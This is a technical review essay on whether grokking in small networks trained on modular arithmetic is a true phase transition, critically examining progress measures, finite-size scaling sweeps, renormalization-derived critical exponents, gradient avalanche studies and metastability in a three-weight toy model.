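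The trained network represents each number a by the angles 2πka/113, where k takes five whole-number values that act as frequencies. At each frequency, it adds the angles for a and b and gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). It then sums each candidate's scores over the five frequencies. The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency, but at any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998, so one frequency would only slightly separate the correct answer from that wrong one. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made the loss much worse, and removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

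Once the team knew the five frequencies, they calculated two progress measures for earlier stages of the same run. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it measures how well the new algorithm works on its own. The excluded loss is the training loss when those five are removed. Removing them barely affects a memorized solution, which is spread over all frequencies, so the excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

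| Epochs | Ordinary losses | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | training loss falls, test loss stays high | falls | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | both flat | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | test loss drops | levels off | continues to fall |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was replacing memorized answers with the algorithm while the training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only in the last stage, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from "the gradual amplification of structured mechanisms" rather than a sudden shift.

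This is good evidence that the test curve hides a lot of earlier learning, but it is less clear that everything inside the network changes gradually. The restricted loss bends when the test loss starts to drop, and during the last stage the network's weights shrink sharply and its frequencies become sharply sparser. The choice of measure also matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nobody watching the run at epoch 2,000 would have known which five frequencies to follow. Nanda and colleagues say they lack a general notion of criticality that would predict when the change will come.

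### What the objection leaves standing

A defender of real phase transitions can concede that bends in loss curves, step-count diagrams and peaks measured at a single network size don't establish one. But loose use of the term elsewhere doesn't refute a claim that specifies the limit in which the transition occurs. Rubin and colleagues specify which quantities grow and at what rates, and their theory predicts a change that sharpens as those quantities grow. The theory may be wrong about the networks that grok, but experiments are needed to settle that.

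Hidden gradual growth is also compatible with a phase transition. Training changes the weights in small steps, so researchers can find some smoothly changing quantity in almost any run, whether or not larger systems have a transition. When water freezes, the crystal grows molecule by molecule and the mass of ice is a good progress measure, but the freezing point is still a thermodynamic singularity. Nanda and colleagues' measures follow one network trained on one fraction of the data, so they cannot show how the final state depends on the amount of data.

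The linear student has both features at once. Its loss falls smoothly in time, but its final test loss depends on λ = d/N, the number of dimensions per example. Below λ = 1, the examples cover every direction and the final loss is zero. Above λ = 1, some directions receive no training signal, and the final loss is 1 − 1/λ, or 0.09 with 10% more dimensions than examples. The curve has a kink at λ = 1. For a very strict tolerance, the delay between training and test accuracy is

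ln[1/(1 − √λ)]/[2η(1 − √λ)²],

which diverges at the same point. Fitting the training data slows down by the same factor of 1/(1 − √λ)², so relative to the fitting time the delay diverges only as a logarithm. In a finite sample with N = d, the slowest direction relaxes in a time of order N², so the divergence is exact only in the limit of infinite size, as a transition requires.

Beck and colleagues, the three researchers who had called grokking in this model an artifact of accuracy, conjectured a year later that grokking happens near critical points. The two claims are consistent because the first is about a moment in training and the second is about the amount of data.

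For modular addition, the progress measures could also support the case that grokking is a phase transition in the physical sense. The strength of the frequencies that a network uses would be an order parameter tied to its mechanism. Researchers could measure it at the end of long runs, for many training fractions and several values of p, and see whether its curves sharpen as p grows, as they would in a physical transition, or settle on a fixed shape.

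## Does grokking sharpen as the task grows?

In March 2026, Bi and colleagues published an experiment much like this. They trained almost 10,000 copies of a small transformer on modular addition tables, varying the size of the table and the share of it used for training, and compared the networks' final states.

### The experiment

The modulus p measures system size, and the training fraction f is the control parameter. All the moduli are prime, which keeps the addition tables of the same kind. A composite modulus such as 15 would contain smaller copies of addition mod 3 and mod 5. The network has two layers, four attention heads and a width of 128, so it represents each token with 128 numbers. Training is the same at every p and uses AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and batches of 512 examples for up to 40,000 steps.

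The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 seeds for each combination. A denser follow-up covered six primes from 149 to 397 and eleven fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, again with 50 seeds each.

To get an order parameter, Bi and colleagues feed the network up to 7,600 held-out pairs, record the 128 activations of its last hidden layer, and find the directions along which these vary most. They then calculate

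m = ln(variance along the five strongest directions / variance along the other 123),

which they call the spectral head–tail contrast. It is 2.2 when the top five directions carry 90% of the variance, 0 when they carry half, and −3.2 when all 128 directions carry the same amount. A network that represents numbers by a few waves should have a high m. Unlike the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues, m does not require anyone to know which frequencies the network will end up using. The value for each run is an average over its last 40 checkpoints, which span about 1,000 steps.

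### Crossings, a growing peak and an open question

The unscaled curves of m against f became steeper as p increased. Bi and colleagues calculated the Binder cumulant U4 across the 50 seeds at each point. The U4 curves for different primes crossed near a common fraction, which did not drift significantly with p.

They also tracked the peak of the variance across seeds, their stand-in for the susceptibility. They fitted it with a power of p, as expected for a transition, and with A(1 − e^(−bp)), which levels off, as expected for a crossover. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalizes extra parameters, but both formulas have two, so the comparison depends on their squared errors. In the first sweep, the AIC difference of 11.4 means that the second formula's squared error was 2.4 times the power law's. In the follow-up, which has only six primes, the difference of 16.8 means that it was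 16 times the power law's.

| | First sweep (p = 53 to 251) | Follow-up (p = 149 to 397) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical fraction | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of the power law | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U4, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

Subtraction and multiplication, which they tested only in the first sweep, gave crossings near 0.465 and 0.431 and AIC differences of 9.2 and 8.7.

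Bi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this network is a transition, not a crossover, but they leave its order open. In the first sweep, the lowest value of U4 tended to zero, which suggests a continuous transition. In the follow-up, it became negative at the two largest primes, as it can at a first-order transition. Near a first-order transition, the seeds should also split into two groups by their values of m, but at p = 307 and 397 these values still formed a single peak. A weak first-order transition could look like this at moderate sizes, so leaving the order open is reasonable.

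The crossings are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Near the boundary, the first sweep has data only at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50, so each crossing depends on interpolation across a wide gap. Where the curves crossed more than once, the team kept the main branch of crossings and dropped the outliers. The follow-up covered only the range from 0.36 to 0.46. If the reported spread of 0.019 is a standard deviation, it is not much smaller than the 0.029 expected from crossings scattered evenly over that range.

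### What else changes with p

Bi and colleagues varied p rather than the network's width because changing the width would produce a different model. But increasing p also changes the system, even when the network stays fixed. Calculations from their settings at f = 0.4 show that several ratios change a great deal over the range of p they studied.

| p | Training examples | Passes through them in 40,000 steps | Weights in the network | Bits needed to memorize the answers |
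|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1,124 | 18,000 | 407,000 | 6,400 |
| 127 | 6,452 | 3,200 | 426,000 | 45,000 |
| 251 | 25,200 | 810 | 457,000 | 201,000 |
| 397 | 63,044 | 325 | 495,000 | 544,000 |

At p = 53, the network has about 60 weights for every bit it would need to memorize. At p = 397, it has fewer weights than bits, so memorization would take up much more of its capacity. The network at p = 53 also trains on each example 56 times as often as the one at p = 397, but weight decay acts at every step, so it is applied equally often at both sizes.

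A network with a width of 128 dimensions can give at most 128 numbers mutually perpendicular representations. Nine of the 13 primes in the first sweep are below that limit and all six in the follow-up are above it, so the two sweeps may be measuring somewhat different systems. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck could shift far beyond their range of p, but they regard the orderly sharpening as a sign that it has not shifted within that range.

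Rubin and colleagues' theory specifies how width, data and input dimension must grow together. No such theory exists for this transformer, so nobody knows which ratios must stay constant. The modulus is still a sensible measure of size, but the evidence would be much stronger if the transformer's width grew with it.

Other researchers have enlarged the network instead. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) uses widths from 16 to 128, and *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses eight hidden-layer sizes. Both measure an exponent D, which describes how the largest cascades of gradient activity grow with network size. Both report that D crosses 1 at grokking, but in opposite directions: it falls from 1.12 to 0.92 in the first paper and rises to about 1.20 in the second. Both track D during training, so neither tests for a boundary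 in the amount of data.

### Is the variance across seeds a susceptibility?

For a magnet, the susceptibility is proportional to the variance times the volume. Bi and colleagues instead multiply the variance by the number of seeds, which is always 50. They correctly point out that a constant factor can't affect whether the peak grows or levels off. But without a factor that grows with p, a first-order transition with a fixed jump would produce a plateau, which their test would misclassify as a crossover.

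The variance can still grow here because m has no upper limit. If half the seeds are in each of two states, a gap of 2 between the states gives a variance of 1, and a gap of 4 gives a variance of 4. The curves for larger primes steepen and also shift upward, so at least part of the growing peak may come from a widening gap. Dividing the variance by the squared gap would separate this effect from sharpening.

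The comparison with A(1 − e^(−bp)) is also a weak test. That curve bends downward everywhere, so it can never grow faster than in proportion to p. If the peak grows faster than that, the power law will fit better even if the peak levels off at p = 1,000. Bi and colleagues describe their comparison as a test against one simple saturating curve, and it rules out only that curve.

The ensemble differs from a thermal one. At each p and f, all 50 runs share one training set, so they differ only in their starting weights and other random choices during training. If that training set is unusually helpful, averaging over seeds will not correct for it. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each run its own training set and starting weights. They warn that even this ensemble is not thermal, since it mixes the effects of optimization with those of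 data sampling.

Researchers could test the link between fluctuation and response directly. They could add a small reward for concentrated activations to the training loss and check whether the resulting shift in the average m grows with p in the same way as the variance.

### Where the logarithm is zero

In a magnet, zero magnetization is a natural reference point because up and down are equivalent. The zero of m only marks where the top five directions carry exactly half of the variance, and U4 depends on this choice. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s,

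U4 = 2μ⁴/[3(μ² + s²)²].

A bell curve with μ = 1 and s = 0.5 has a U4 of 0.43. Adding 1 to every value of m leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged but raises U4 to 0.59. Two bell curves with different spreads can therefore have equal U4 with one choice of zero and unequal U4 with another, so moving the zero can move the crossings. Changing the number of directions in the numerator shifts the zero. Bi and colleagues tried three, five and ten directions. Three and five gave similar crossings, but ten separated the strong directions from the rest less clearly at large p.

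They recognize that U4 loses its usual reference values for such a quantity and call it "Binder-like". They argue that curves for different sizes still cross at a transition if m follows a finite-size scaling form. This is correct, but m has to follow that form when measured from the zero they chose. Subtracting the average of m before calculating the moments would remove the dependence on the zero, but U4 would then measure only the shape of the distribution.

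The negative values are also hard to interpret. The formula above is never negative, so a clearly negative U4 means that the seeds do not follow a bell curve, but it doesn't require two states. A double-exponential distribution centred on zero has a single peak, but its tails are heavier than a bell curve's and its U4 is −1. A few extreme runs in a sample of 50 seeds can have a similar effect. Conversely, if half the seeds were at m = 2 and half at m = 6, U4 would be +0.45 despite the two separate groups. The histograms of m are a better guide than U4 to whether there are two groups, and they show one peak.

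The value of m also depends on how many frequencies a network uses. Each frequency takes up two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Two equally strong frequencies therefore fit within the top five directions and give a large m, while five spread over ten directions and give m = 0, even if the network adds perfectly. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. Some of the variance across seeds may therefore come from networks that all generalize but use different numbers of frequencies. The total strength of the waves, measured as a share of the network's activations, would avoid this problem and could not exceed 1.

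### How many examples modular addition needs

A fixed critical fraction means that the number of examples a network needs grows as p². Theory suggests that this is true early in training but not later.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, analyse two-layer networks that square each neuron's weighted sum. Early on, such a network is in the lazy stage, with fixed features. It also has no initial preference among the numbers, because each one is an arbitrary symbol. It therefore finds the real addition table exactly as hard as any table that results from shuffling the labels of the rows, columns and answers. A limited set of fixed features cannot fit all these shuffled tables well. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, unless the training set contains at least a constant fraction of the p² pairs, the expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs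 zero. (A network can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first, so whether accuracy must also be poor is an open question.)

Once the features can change, fewer examples are enough. The theorem for this case covers networks with at least 8p hidden units that get every training example right by a wide margin relative to their largest weight. Apart from logarithmic factors, the share of wrong answers on new pairs is at most of order

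√(p^(5/3)/n),

where n is the number of examples. The required number thus grows no faster than p^(5/3), and the required fraction falls at least as fast as p^(−1/3). In their experiments, two-layer networks and a one-layer transformer generalized late from 2p^(5/3) examples. That is 41% of the table at p = 113, but would be only 27% at p = 397.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) reports an even smaller data requirement. In Tian's theory, each hidden neuron climbs an energy function whose peaks are waves of a single frequency. With the full table, all these peaks generalize. He proves that a random sample of order p·log p examples preserves them, so the required fraction falls roughly as (log p)/p. In his experiments, which used networks with 2,048 hidden units and 20 seeds per setting, the measured boundary moved to smaller fractions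 as p grew, close to the predicted curve.

Training may not reach a generalizing peak even when one exists. With 20% of the table at p = 127, Tian's networks learned the generalizing waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized at 0.005. The boundary between memorization and generalization in any experiment therefore depends partly on the optimizer.

If these results carry over to transformers that are wide enough and train for long enough, the critical fraction can't stay near 0.4 as p grows. At any fixed fraction, a large enough table would be easy to learn. The transition could still be sharp, but its control parameter would be n/p^(5/3), n/(p·log p) or something similar, and the boundary in f would move towards zero as p grows.

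Bi and colleagues did not find this slide in their experiment. From p = 53 to p = 397, the boundary should fall by a factor of about two under the p^(−1/3) law and about five under the (log p)/p law, but their estimate rose slightly between the two sweeps. One possible but untested explanation is that two effects cancel out. Larger tables provide more examples per number, which lowers the boundary, but the fixed width and falling number of passes could raise it.

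Networks with other settings do generalize at training fractions below 0.39. Nanda and colleagues' transformer did so after training on 30% of the table at p = 113. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports grokking in a two-layer network at p = 59 for fractions from 0.30 to 0.65. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the table at p = 97, on the grounds that networks trained on larger shares generalize without the characteristic delay.

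Truong and colleagues also show that a limit on training steps can mislead. They held the norm of a network's weights at a fixed multiple of its usual value at grokking. The network still generalized, but the time it needed grew exponentially with the norm, roughly tripling when the norm was 15% above its usual value. Under a fixed step limit, the slowest networks looked as if they would never generalize. Some of the runs that define the boundary at 0.4 may also have needed more steps, although they had no such constraint on their weights.

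### Has anyone repeated it?

No independent team appears to have repeated the sweep over training fractions. The nearest attempt is by Chen and colleagues, who cite the earlier experiment and also take p as the size. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on half of the table, for seven values of p. The spread in the times at which runs reached 50% test accuracy, relative to the mean time, shrank roughly as p^(−0.7).

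This is evidence that larger tables make grokking more uniform between runs, but it does not test for a boundary in f. All 30 runs at p = 97 reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, so there was no memorizing phase to compare with. Averaging could also produce the trend without any transition. If the grokking time depends on p roughly independent contributions, its relative spread falls as p^(−0.5), and with p² contributions it falls as 1/p. The measured exponent is between −0.5 and −1.

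*Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) studies a two-layer transformer with the same width and number of heads as Bi and colleagues' model. Over seven moduli p from 23 to 97, the delay before generalization shrank roughly as p^(−1.4). Test accuracy at the moment of memorization rose from about 38% at the three smallest moduli to 76% at the largest. Grokking was therefore disappearing as the task grew, as expected if the required fraction falls with p.

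### Runs that would decide

The most useful next experiment would test larger values of p and increase the width in proportion. If the boundary is at 0.42 for p = 397, the competing laws predict very different positions for it at larger primes.

| How the critical fraction depends on p | p = 397 | p = 797 | p = 1,597 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| p^(−1/3) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
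| (log p)/p | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The batch size should grow as p², so that networks of every size make the same number of passes through their data in the same number of steps. Each run should have its own random training set, and the training fractions should extend well below 0.36. If the boundary moves, the researchers could replot the curves against n/p^(5/3) and n/(p·log p) and look for a common crossing in each plot. Training near the boundary would also need to run well beyond 40,000 steps.

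A smaller first experiment could raise the width from 128 to 256, 512 and 1,024 at p = 397, keeping everything else fixed. If the boundary stays near 0.42, fixing the width did not distort the result. If it drops, the common boundary at p = 53 and p = 397 depends at least partly on the size of the network.

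## Can critical exponents be measured in trained networks?

Continuous transitions have critical exponents, so measuring some in trained networks would be a good test of whether grokking is a continuous transition. Bi and colleagues judged that they could not get any from their data. The primes they used span less than a factor of ten, and the exponents they tried changed with the fitting method and with the operation the network was learning. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reported five exponents for networks that grok. They obtained each one both by fitting power laws to quantities measured during training and by renormalization, a standard method for calculating critical exponents in physics.

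### What renormalization does

Renormalization replaces a system with a coarser version of itself. In a lattice of spins, one merges neighbouring spins into blocks, treats each block as a single spin, and works out how strongly the blocks act on one another. If a block is b spins wide, the correlation length counted in blocks is 1/b of what it was in spins, so it shrinks at every step unless the system is at a critical point, where it stays infinite. At the critical point, the couplings settle at values that further merging doesn't change, called a fixed point. A system that starts slightly off the critical point moves away from the fixed point. Each step multiplies its distance from the critical temperature by b^(y_t) and its magnetic field by b^(y_h). If b = 2 and each step doubles the distance from the critical temperature (y_t = 1), then a system half as far from that temperature has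 twice the correlation length, so ν = 1. In general, ν = 1/y_t.

The two growth rates and the dimension d of the lattice determine the other exponents as well:

α = 2 − d/y_t, β = (d − y_h)/y_t, γ = (2y_h − d)/y_t, δ = y_h/(d − y_h).

Here α describes how the heat capacity diverges, and γ describes how the susceptibility diverges. At the critical temperature, a field h shifts the order parameter by an amount proportional to h^(1/δ). An experimenter can measure all five exponents from curves near the transition without knowing the couplings. If two numbers derived from the couplings correctly predict all five measured exponents, that is strong evidence for a fixed point, and so for a transition. There is no reason to expect such agreement from a crossover.

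### Turning a network into a chain of spins

Chen and colleagues matched the quantities that describe a magnet with those that describe a network, using their 30 runs at p = 97, each with 500 hidden neurons.

| Magnet | Network |
|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | training epoch |
| Field | −(λ − 15)/2, where λ is the weight decay |
| Magnetization | S, the sum of the squares of all weights |
| Susceptibility | variance of S across the 30 runs |
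| Heat capacity | variance of the training loss across the 30 runs |
| Critical temperature | epoch 145, where average test accuracy rises fastest |

The first two rows have some motivation. Near a minimum of the loss, gradient descent shrinks a deviation by a factor of exp(−time × curvature), which resembles the thermal factor exp(−energy/T) with time in place of 1/T. Weight decay adds λS/2 to the loss, much as a field h adds −hM to the energy of a magnet with magnetization M, although Chen and colleagues concede that AdamW does not apply weight decay through the loss. S is also positive on both sides of the transition, whereas a magnetization is zero on one side.

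Renormalization needs neighbours, but hidden neurons have no positions. The team therefore calculated a coupling for each pair, which measures how much a change in the size of one neuron's weights alters the effect on the loss of changing the other's. Two neurons have a strong coupling if they respond to the same examples and contribute to the same outputs. Each neuron i then gets a coordinate v_i, chosen to minimize

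Σ |J_ij|(v_i − v_j)²,

where J_ij is the coupling. The coordinates have to sum to zero and their squares to one, so they cannot all coincide. This places strongly coupled neurons close together, and the order of the coordinates turns the hidden layer into a chain.

Merging neighbours in pairs leaves 250 blocks. The coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their neurons. Chen and colleagues reduced each set of couplings to two numbers, the average strength between nearest neighbours and the average between second neighbours. They calculated these before and after merging, for 13 epochs at each of five weight decays, and fitted a linear map from the pair before merging to the pair after. The map multiplies differences along one direction by 1.57 and along another by −1.62. Changing the weight decay moves the couplings mostly along the first direction, so they took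 1.57 as the growth factor for the field and 1.62 as the growth factor for temperature. Since b = 2, this gives y_h = 0.652 and y_t = 0.692. With d = 1 for a chain, the formulas give all five exponents.

| Exponent | Source of the direct value | Direct | Renormalization | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | variance of the loss, epochs 107 to 133 | 0.549 | 0.556 | 1.2% |
| β | change in S since epoch 145, epochs 180 to 256 | 0.545 | 0.503 | 8.3% |
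| γ | variance of S, epochs 153 to 171 | 0.480 | 0.438 | 9.7% |
| ν | spread of grokking times for seven values of p | 1.400 | 1.444 | 3.1% |
| δ | change in S with weight decay at epoch 145 | 2.001 | 1.870 | 7.0% |

Chen and colleagues summarize this as agreement within 1 to 10%. The direct values also nearly satisfy relations between exponents that the renormalization values satisfy automatically. For example, α + 2β + γ should be 2, and the direct values give 2.12.

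### Are the direct values critical exponents?

The paper gives no error bars, and its fits for α, β and γ cover narrow ranges. In each fit, the largest distance from epoch 145 is only about three times the smallest, and the fitted quantity changes by less than a factor of two. Many smooth curves look like power laws over such a range.

The fit for β is the most doubtful. Every run had grokked by epoch 182, so a window that begins at epoch 180 mostly covers weight changes after grokking. If S approached its final value exponentially from epoch 145 on, with a time constant of 60 epochs, a power-law fit over the same window would give an exponent of about 0.55 and stay within 4% of the exponential curve.

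The exponents also depend on the choice of critical epoch. The variance of S, which stands in for the susceptibility, peaks at epoch 118, not 145. If the decline that gave γ = 0.48 is measured from epoch 118 instead, the exponent becomes about 1.4. The window for α includes epoch 118, so a power law centred there could not describe the data in that window. In a finite system the peak can lie away from the critical point, but with p = 97 and ν = 1.4 the natural scale for this offset is about 6 epochs, and the actual offset is 27. Finite size could still explain the offset if its relative size shrinks as p^(−1/1.4) for larger p, which Chen and colleagues could check with more runs of the same kind.

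Symmetry puts the critical field of a magnet at zero, but nothing singles out a weight decay of 15. The team used this value for their main runs and then defined it as critical. If both the temperature and the field direction grow under merging, the singularity exists at only one combination of epoch and weight decay, as in a magnet. Grokking at a weight decay of 14 or 16 should then be only a crossover, a prediction the team did not test. It would be surprising if networks trained at 15 were special in this way.

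The value of ν has better support. It comes from a separate set of 350 runs. When the team rescaled time around each modulus's average grokking time, the accuracy curves for all seven moduli nearly coincided. The best fits were ν = 1.50 for the accuracy curves and 1.39 for the distribution of grokking times. However, the curves sharpen in relative time, which smooth growth can also produce without any collective effect. The renormalization and direct-fit values of ν also refer to different sizes. Renormalization describes correlations along a chain of neurons, whereas the direct fit varies p and keeps the number of neurons at 500. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the same scaling governs both. If the scaling depends on the chain's length, using 5,000 neurons at p = 97 should narrow the relative spread of grokking times to about a fifth of its value at 500.

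### Is there a fixed point?

In a one-dimensional magnet with short-range forces, flipping every spin to the right of some point takes a fixed amount of energy, however long the chain is. A longer chain has more places where such a break can occur. So at any temperature above zero, a long enough chain splits into segments that point up and segments that point down, and there is no phase transition.

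The chain of neurons avoids this problem only because its couplings are not short-range. On average, the nearest pairs have couplings just 2.1 times as strong as the farthest pairs. But Chen and colleagues note that the relation dν = 2 − α, which their formulas imply, assumes short-range forces. The formulas could still hold if the number of neurons took the place of distance, as the number of spins does in a magnet where every spin acts on every other. The order of the neurons would then hardly matter. Chen and colleagues showed that a random order removes the decay of coupling with distance, but they did not repeat the renormalization with a random order. If that gave the same exponents, the exponents would not depend on how the neurons are arranged in the chain.

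The fitted map also relies on very little data. Its weighting favours points near epoch 145 and a weight decay of 15 so strongly that five of the 65 combinations carry about 97% of the total weight. The fit therefore estimates three numbers for each of the two couplings almost entirely from five points. The paper doesn't explain its choice of widths for the weighting or report results for other widths.

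A growth factor above 1 can arise here without a fixed point. Each block coupling is a sum of four neuron couplings. The sum of four unrelated couplings with random signs is about twice as strong, on average, as a single coupling, so any difference in overall strength between two networks would also double. For continuous variables like these, a standard renormalization step rescales the blocks to compensate for such trivial growth. Chen and colleagues use plain block averages and do not show that the couplings stay the same under merging at epoch 145.

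The two growth factors are also linked. The diagonal entries of the fitted map nearly cancel, so the factors are almost equal in size and opposite in sign, about ±1.59. All five exponents then follow from a single number, y ≈ 0.67, and come out as 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 1.49 and 2.05, all within 12% of the direct values. The negative sign means that each merging step would turn a network slightly above the critical temperature into one slightly below it. Chen and colleagues attribute the negative sign to reducing the couplings to two numbers, and they square the map to remove it. They could check the squaring by merging neurons in groups of four and comparing the result with the squared map.

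### Avalanches in the gradients

A different proposal relies on self-organized criticality, in which a slowly driven system moves to a critical state by itself, without any parameter being set to a critical value. The usual example is a sandpile that grows grain by grain until its slope is so steep that one more grain can set off an avalanche of any size. In April 2026, the physicist Ping Wang published two studies of whether such avalanches occur in the gradients of networks during training.

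Both studies treat each weight as a node in a random graph unrelated to the network's own connections. A node is active if its gradient is among the largest 10% in absolute value. It passes on 30% of its gradient, split equally among its neighbours, which may push some of them over the same threshold. The process runs for up to 20 rounds, and the size of the avalanche is the total number of node activations. The exponent D, or "effective dimension", comes from fitting the size of the largest avalanche to N^D across networks with different numbers of weights N.

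*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* covers XOR, a task in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* adds modular addition. The last two rows of the table show D converted to the number of activations per weight in the largest avalanche.

| | XOR | Modular addition (p = 59) |
|---|---|---|
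| Network | one hidden layer, 81 to 2,001 weights | transformer, 6,635 to 115,003 weights |
| Data | four patterns, no separate test set | 80% of the table, tested on the rest |
| D before the change | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| D after the change | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| Largest network compared with smallest, before | 27% fewer | 41% more |
| Largest network compared with smallest, after | 90% more | 20% fewer |

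Most avalanches in a sandpile are tiny, but here the top 10% of gradients are always active, so every avalanche includes at least a tenth of the weights and D is bound to be fairly close to 1. Random Gaussian gradients give D = 0.99 on five kinds of graph. Wang acknowledges this and relies on D crossing 1 at the moment of learning instead of on its value. The XOR study also says that power-law fits to the avalanche sizes in a single network are unreliable, because the sizes cover too small a range.

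In the modular-addition study, Wang applied the same formula for D and the same alignment in time to both tasks, and D still rose for XOR and fell for addition, so different definitions do not explain the opposite directions. The measuring procedure does not explain them either. In the original XOR runs, the redistributed gradients also updated the weights. When Wang computed the avalanches on copies to avoid affecting training, D changed by at most 0.11 for XOR and 0.14 for addition around the transition. These changes are smaller than the total change in D, but large enough to make the exact time of the crossing uncertain.

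The remaining candidates are the task, network type, optimizer and amount of data, which all differ between the two cases. Learning XOR is also not grokking in the usual sense, because the network trains on all four patterns and there are no unseen ones to generalize to. The XOR study nevertheless calls the modular addition result an "identical" signature.

The two systems approach D = 1 from opposite sides, but both pass through it and end up on the other side. This counts against Wang's interpretation of D = 1 as an attractor that draws both systems in. The modular-addition study also calls D = 1 a separatrix, a boundary from which trajectories on either side move away, which conflicts with calling it an attractor.

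The negative controls are transformers that did not learn modular addition within the training budget. Their D stayed above 1, and at epoch 100 it was about 1.75, compared with 1.02 for runs that later generalized. This large gap could serve as an early warning of grokking.

The comparison with runs that never grok is weaker evidence for a critical crossing. Networks of different widths grok at anywhere from 29 to 3,000 epochs, and in the runs that grok, D clearly crosses 1 only after Wang aligns each run to its own grokking time. Failed runs have no grokking time, so the comparison uses ordinary epochs, where D doesn't clearly cross 1 in the successful runs either. The failed runs also include widths missing from the successful set, which can change the fitted D. A fairer control would align each failed run to the grokking time of a successful run of the same width.

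Neither study can test whether the change in D sharpens with size, since every value of D already uses all the sizes.

### Do the exponents match a known class?

Physicists group systems with the same critical exponents into universality classes. Most of the exponents reported for grokking describe different quantities, so they cannot be compared directly. Žunkovič and Ilievski's exponents describe how the test error falls to zero. They vary with the dimension of the data and, in fully trained tensor networks, with the weight penalty, so they are not universal. Wang's D relates avalanche size to the number of weights and has no counterpart in the other studies. Wang leaves the universality class open, as do Bi and colleagues.

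Only Chen and colleagues give a full set of exponents to compare with solved models. Because the solved models have no distances, ν in the table below describes how the width of a transition shrinks with the number of units N, as N^(−1/ν).

| | α | β | γ | ν | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, direct | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Chen and colleagues, renormalization | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.44 | 1.87 |
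| Mean-field magnet | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Percolation on a random graph | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean-field spinodal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 2 |

The measured values are within 10% of the exponents at a mean-field spinodal, where a metastable state disappears, but do not fit the magnet or percolation. Chen and colleagues do not make this comparison. Close to a spinodal, the free energy has the form −εx + x³/3, where x is the order parameter measured from its value at the spinodal. A change in either temperature or field can produce the small quantity ε, so both have the same growth rate under renormalization. The minimum is at x = √ε, which gives β = 1/2 and δ = 2. The slope of √ε gives γ = 1/2. The depth of the minimum is proportional to ε^(3/2), so α is also 1/2. Finite size matters when N·ε^(3/2) is about 1, which gives ν = 3/2. Both growth factors are therefore 2^(2/3), or 1.59,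 the size of both factors in the fitted map.

So a formula with no information about the neurons' couplings matches the direct values about as well as the renormalization does. The match with a spinodal may still be a coincidence, because the fits are so short. A metastable state exists on only one side of its spinodal, but Chen and colleagues took α from data before epoch 145 and β and γ from data after it. Square roots like this one also appear in smooth equations with very few variables, so they do not imply a collective transition. No universality class has good support. To establish one, researchers would have to change details such as the activation function, optimizer or width and obtain the same exponents, with the critical point and fit windows fixed in advance.

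## Does grokking show metastable states and hysteresis?

A spinodal exists only where there is a metastable state, and experimenters can look for metastable states without measuring any exponents. If networks have them, two networks trained on the same data with the same settings can end up in different states, depending on where they start. Slowly sweeping the control parameter up and back down should show hysteresis, with the two curves forming a loop. How long a network stays in the metastable state should depend on how much noise is available to carry it over the barrier.

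Critical slowing down at a continuous transition can also produce a loop, but that loop closes as the sweep slows down.

### Three weights in a chain

Three weights are enough for a metastable state. Suppose a network multiplies its input by each weight in turn, and its only training example has input 1 and label 1. If all three weights equal a, the output is a³. With weight decay of strength L, the loss is

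F = (1 − a³)²/2 + (3/2)L·a².

(Nothing is lost by making the weights equal, because they have the same size at every stationary point with a nonzero output.)

The slope of F is zero at a = 0, where the network has learned nothing, and wherever a(1 − a³) = L. The left side of this equation rises from zero at a = 0 to 0.47 at a = 0.63, then falls back to zero at a = 1, so the equation has two solutions when L is below 0.47. The larger solution is a minimum of F, the learned state, and the smaller is the top of the barrier between the learned and unlearned states. At either solution, the loss exceeds that of the unlearned state by u(1 − 2u)/2, where u = a³ is the output. The difference is zero at u = 0.5, which corresponds to L = 0.397. As weight decay falls past that value, the output of the lowest-loss state jumps from 0 to 0.5.

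| Weight decay L | Output in the learned state | Loss of the learned state relative to the unlearned | Barrier out of the unlearned state | Barrier out of the learned state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.38 | +0.046 | 0.052 | 0.006 |
| 0.397 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | −0.101 | 0.014 | 0.115 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | −0.355 | 0.0005 | 0.356 |

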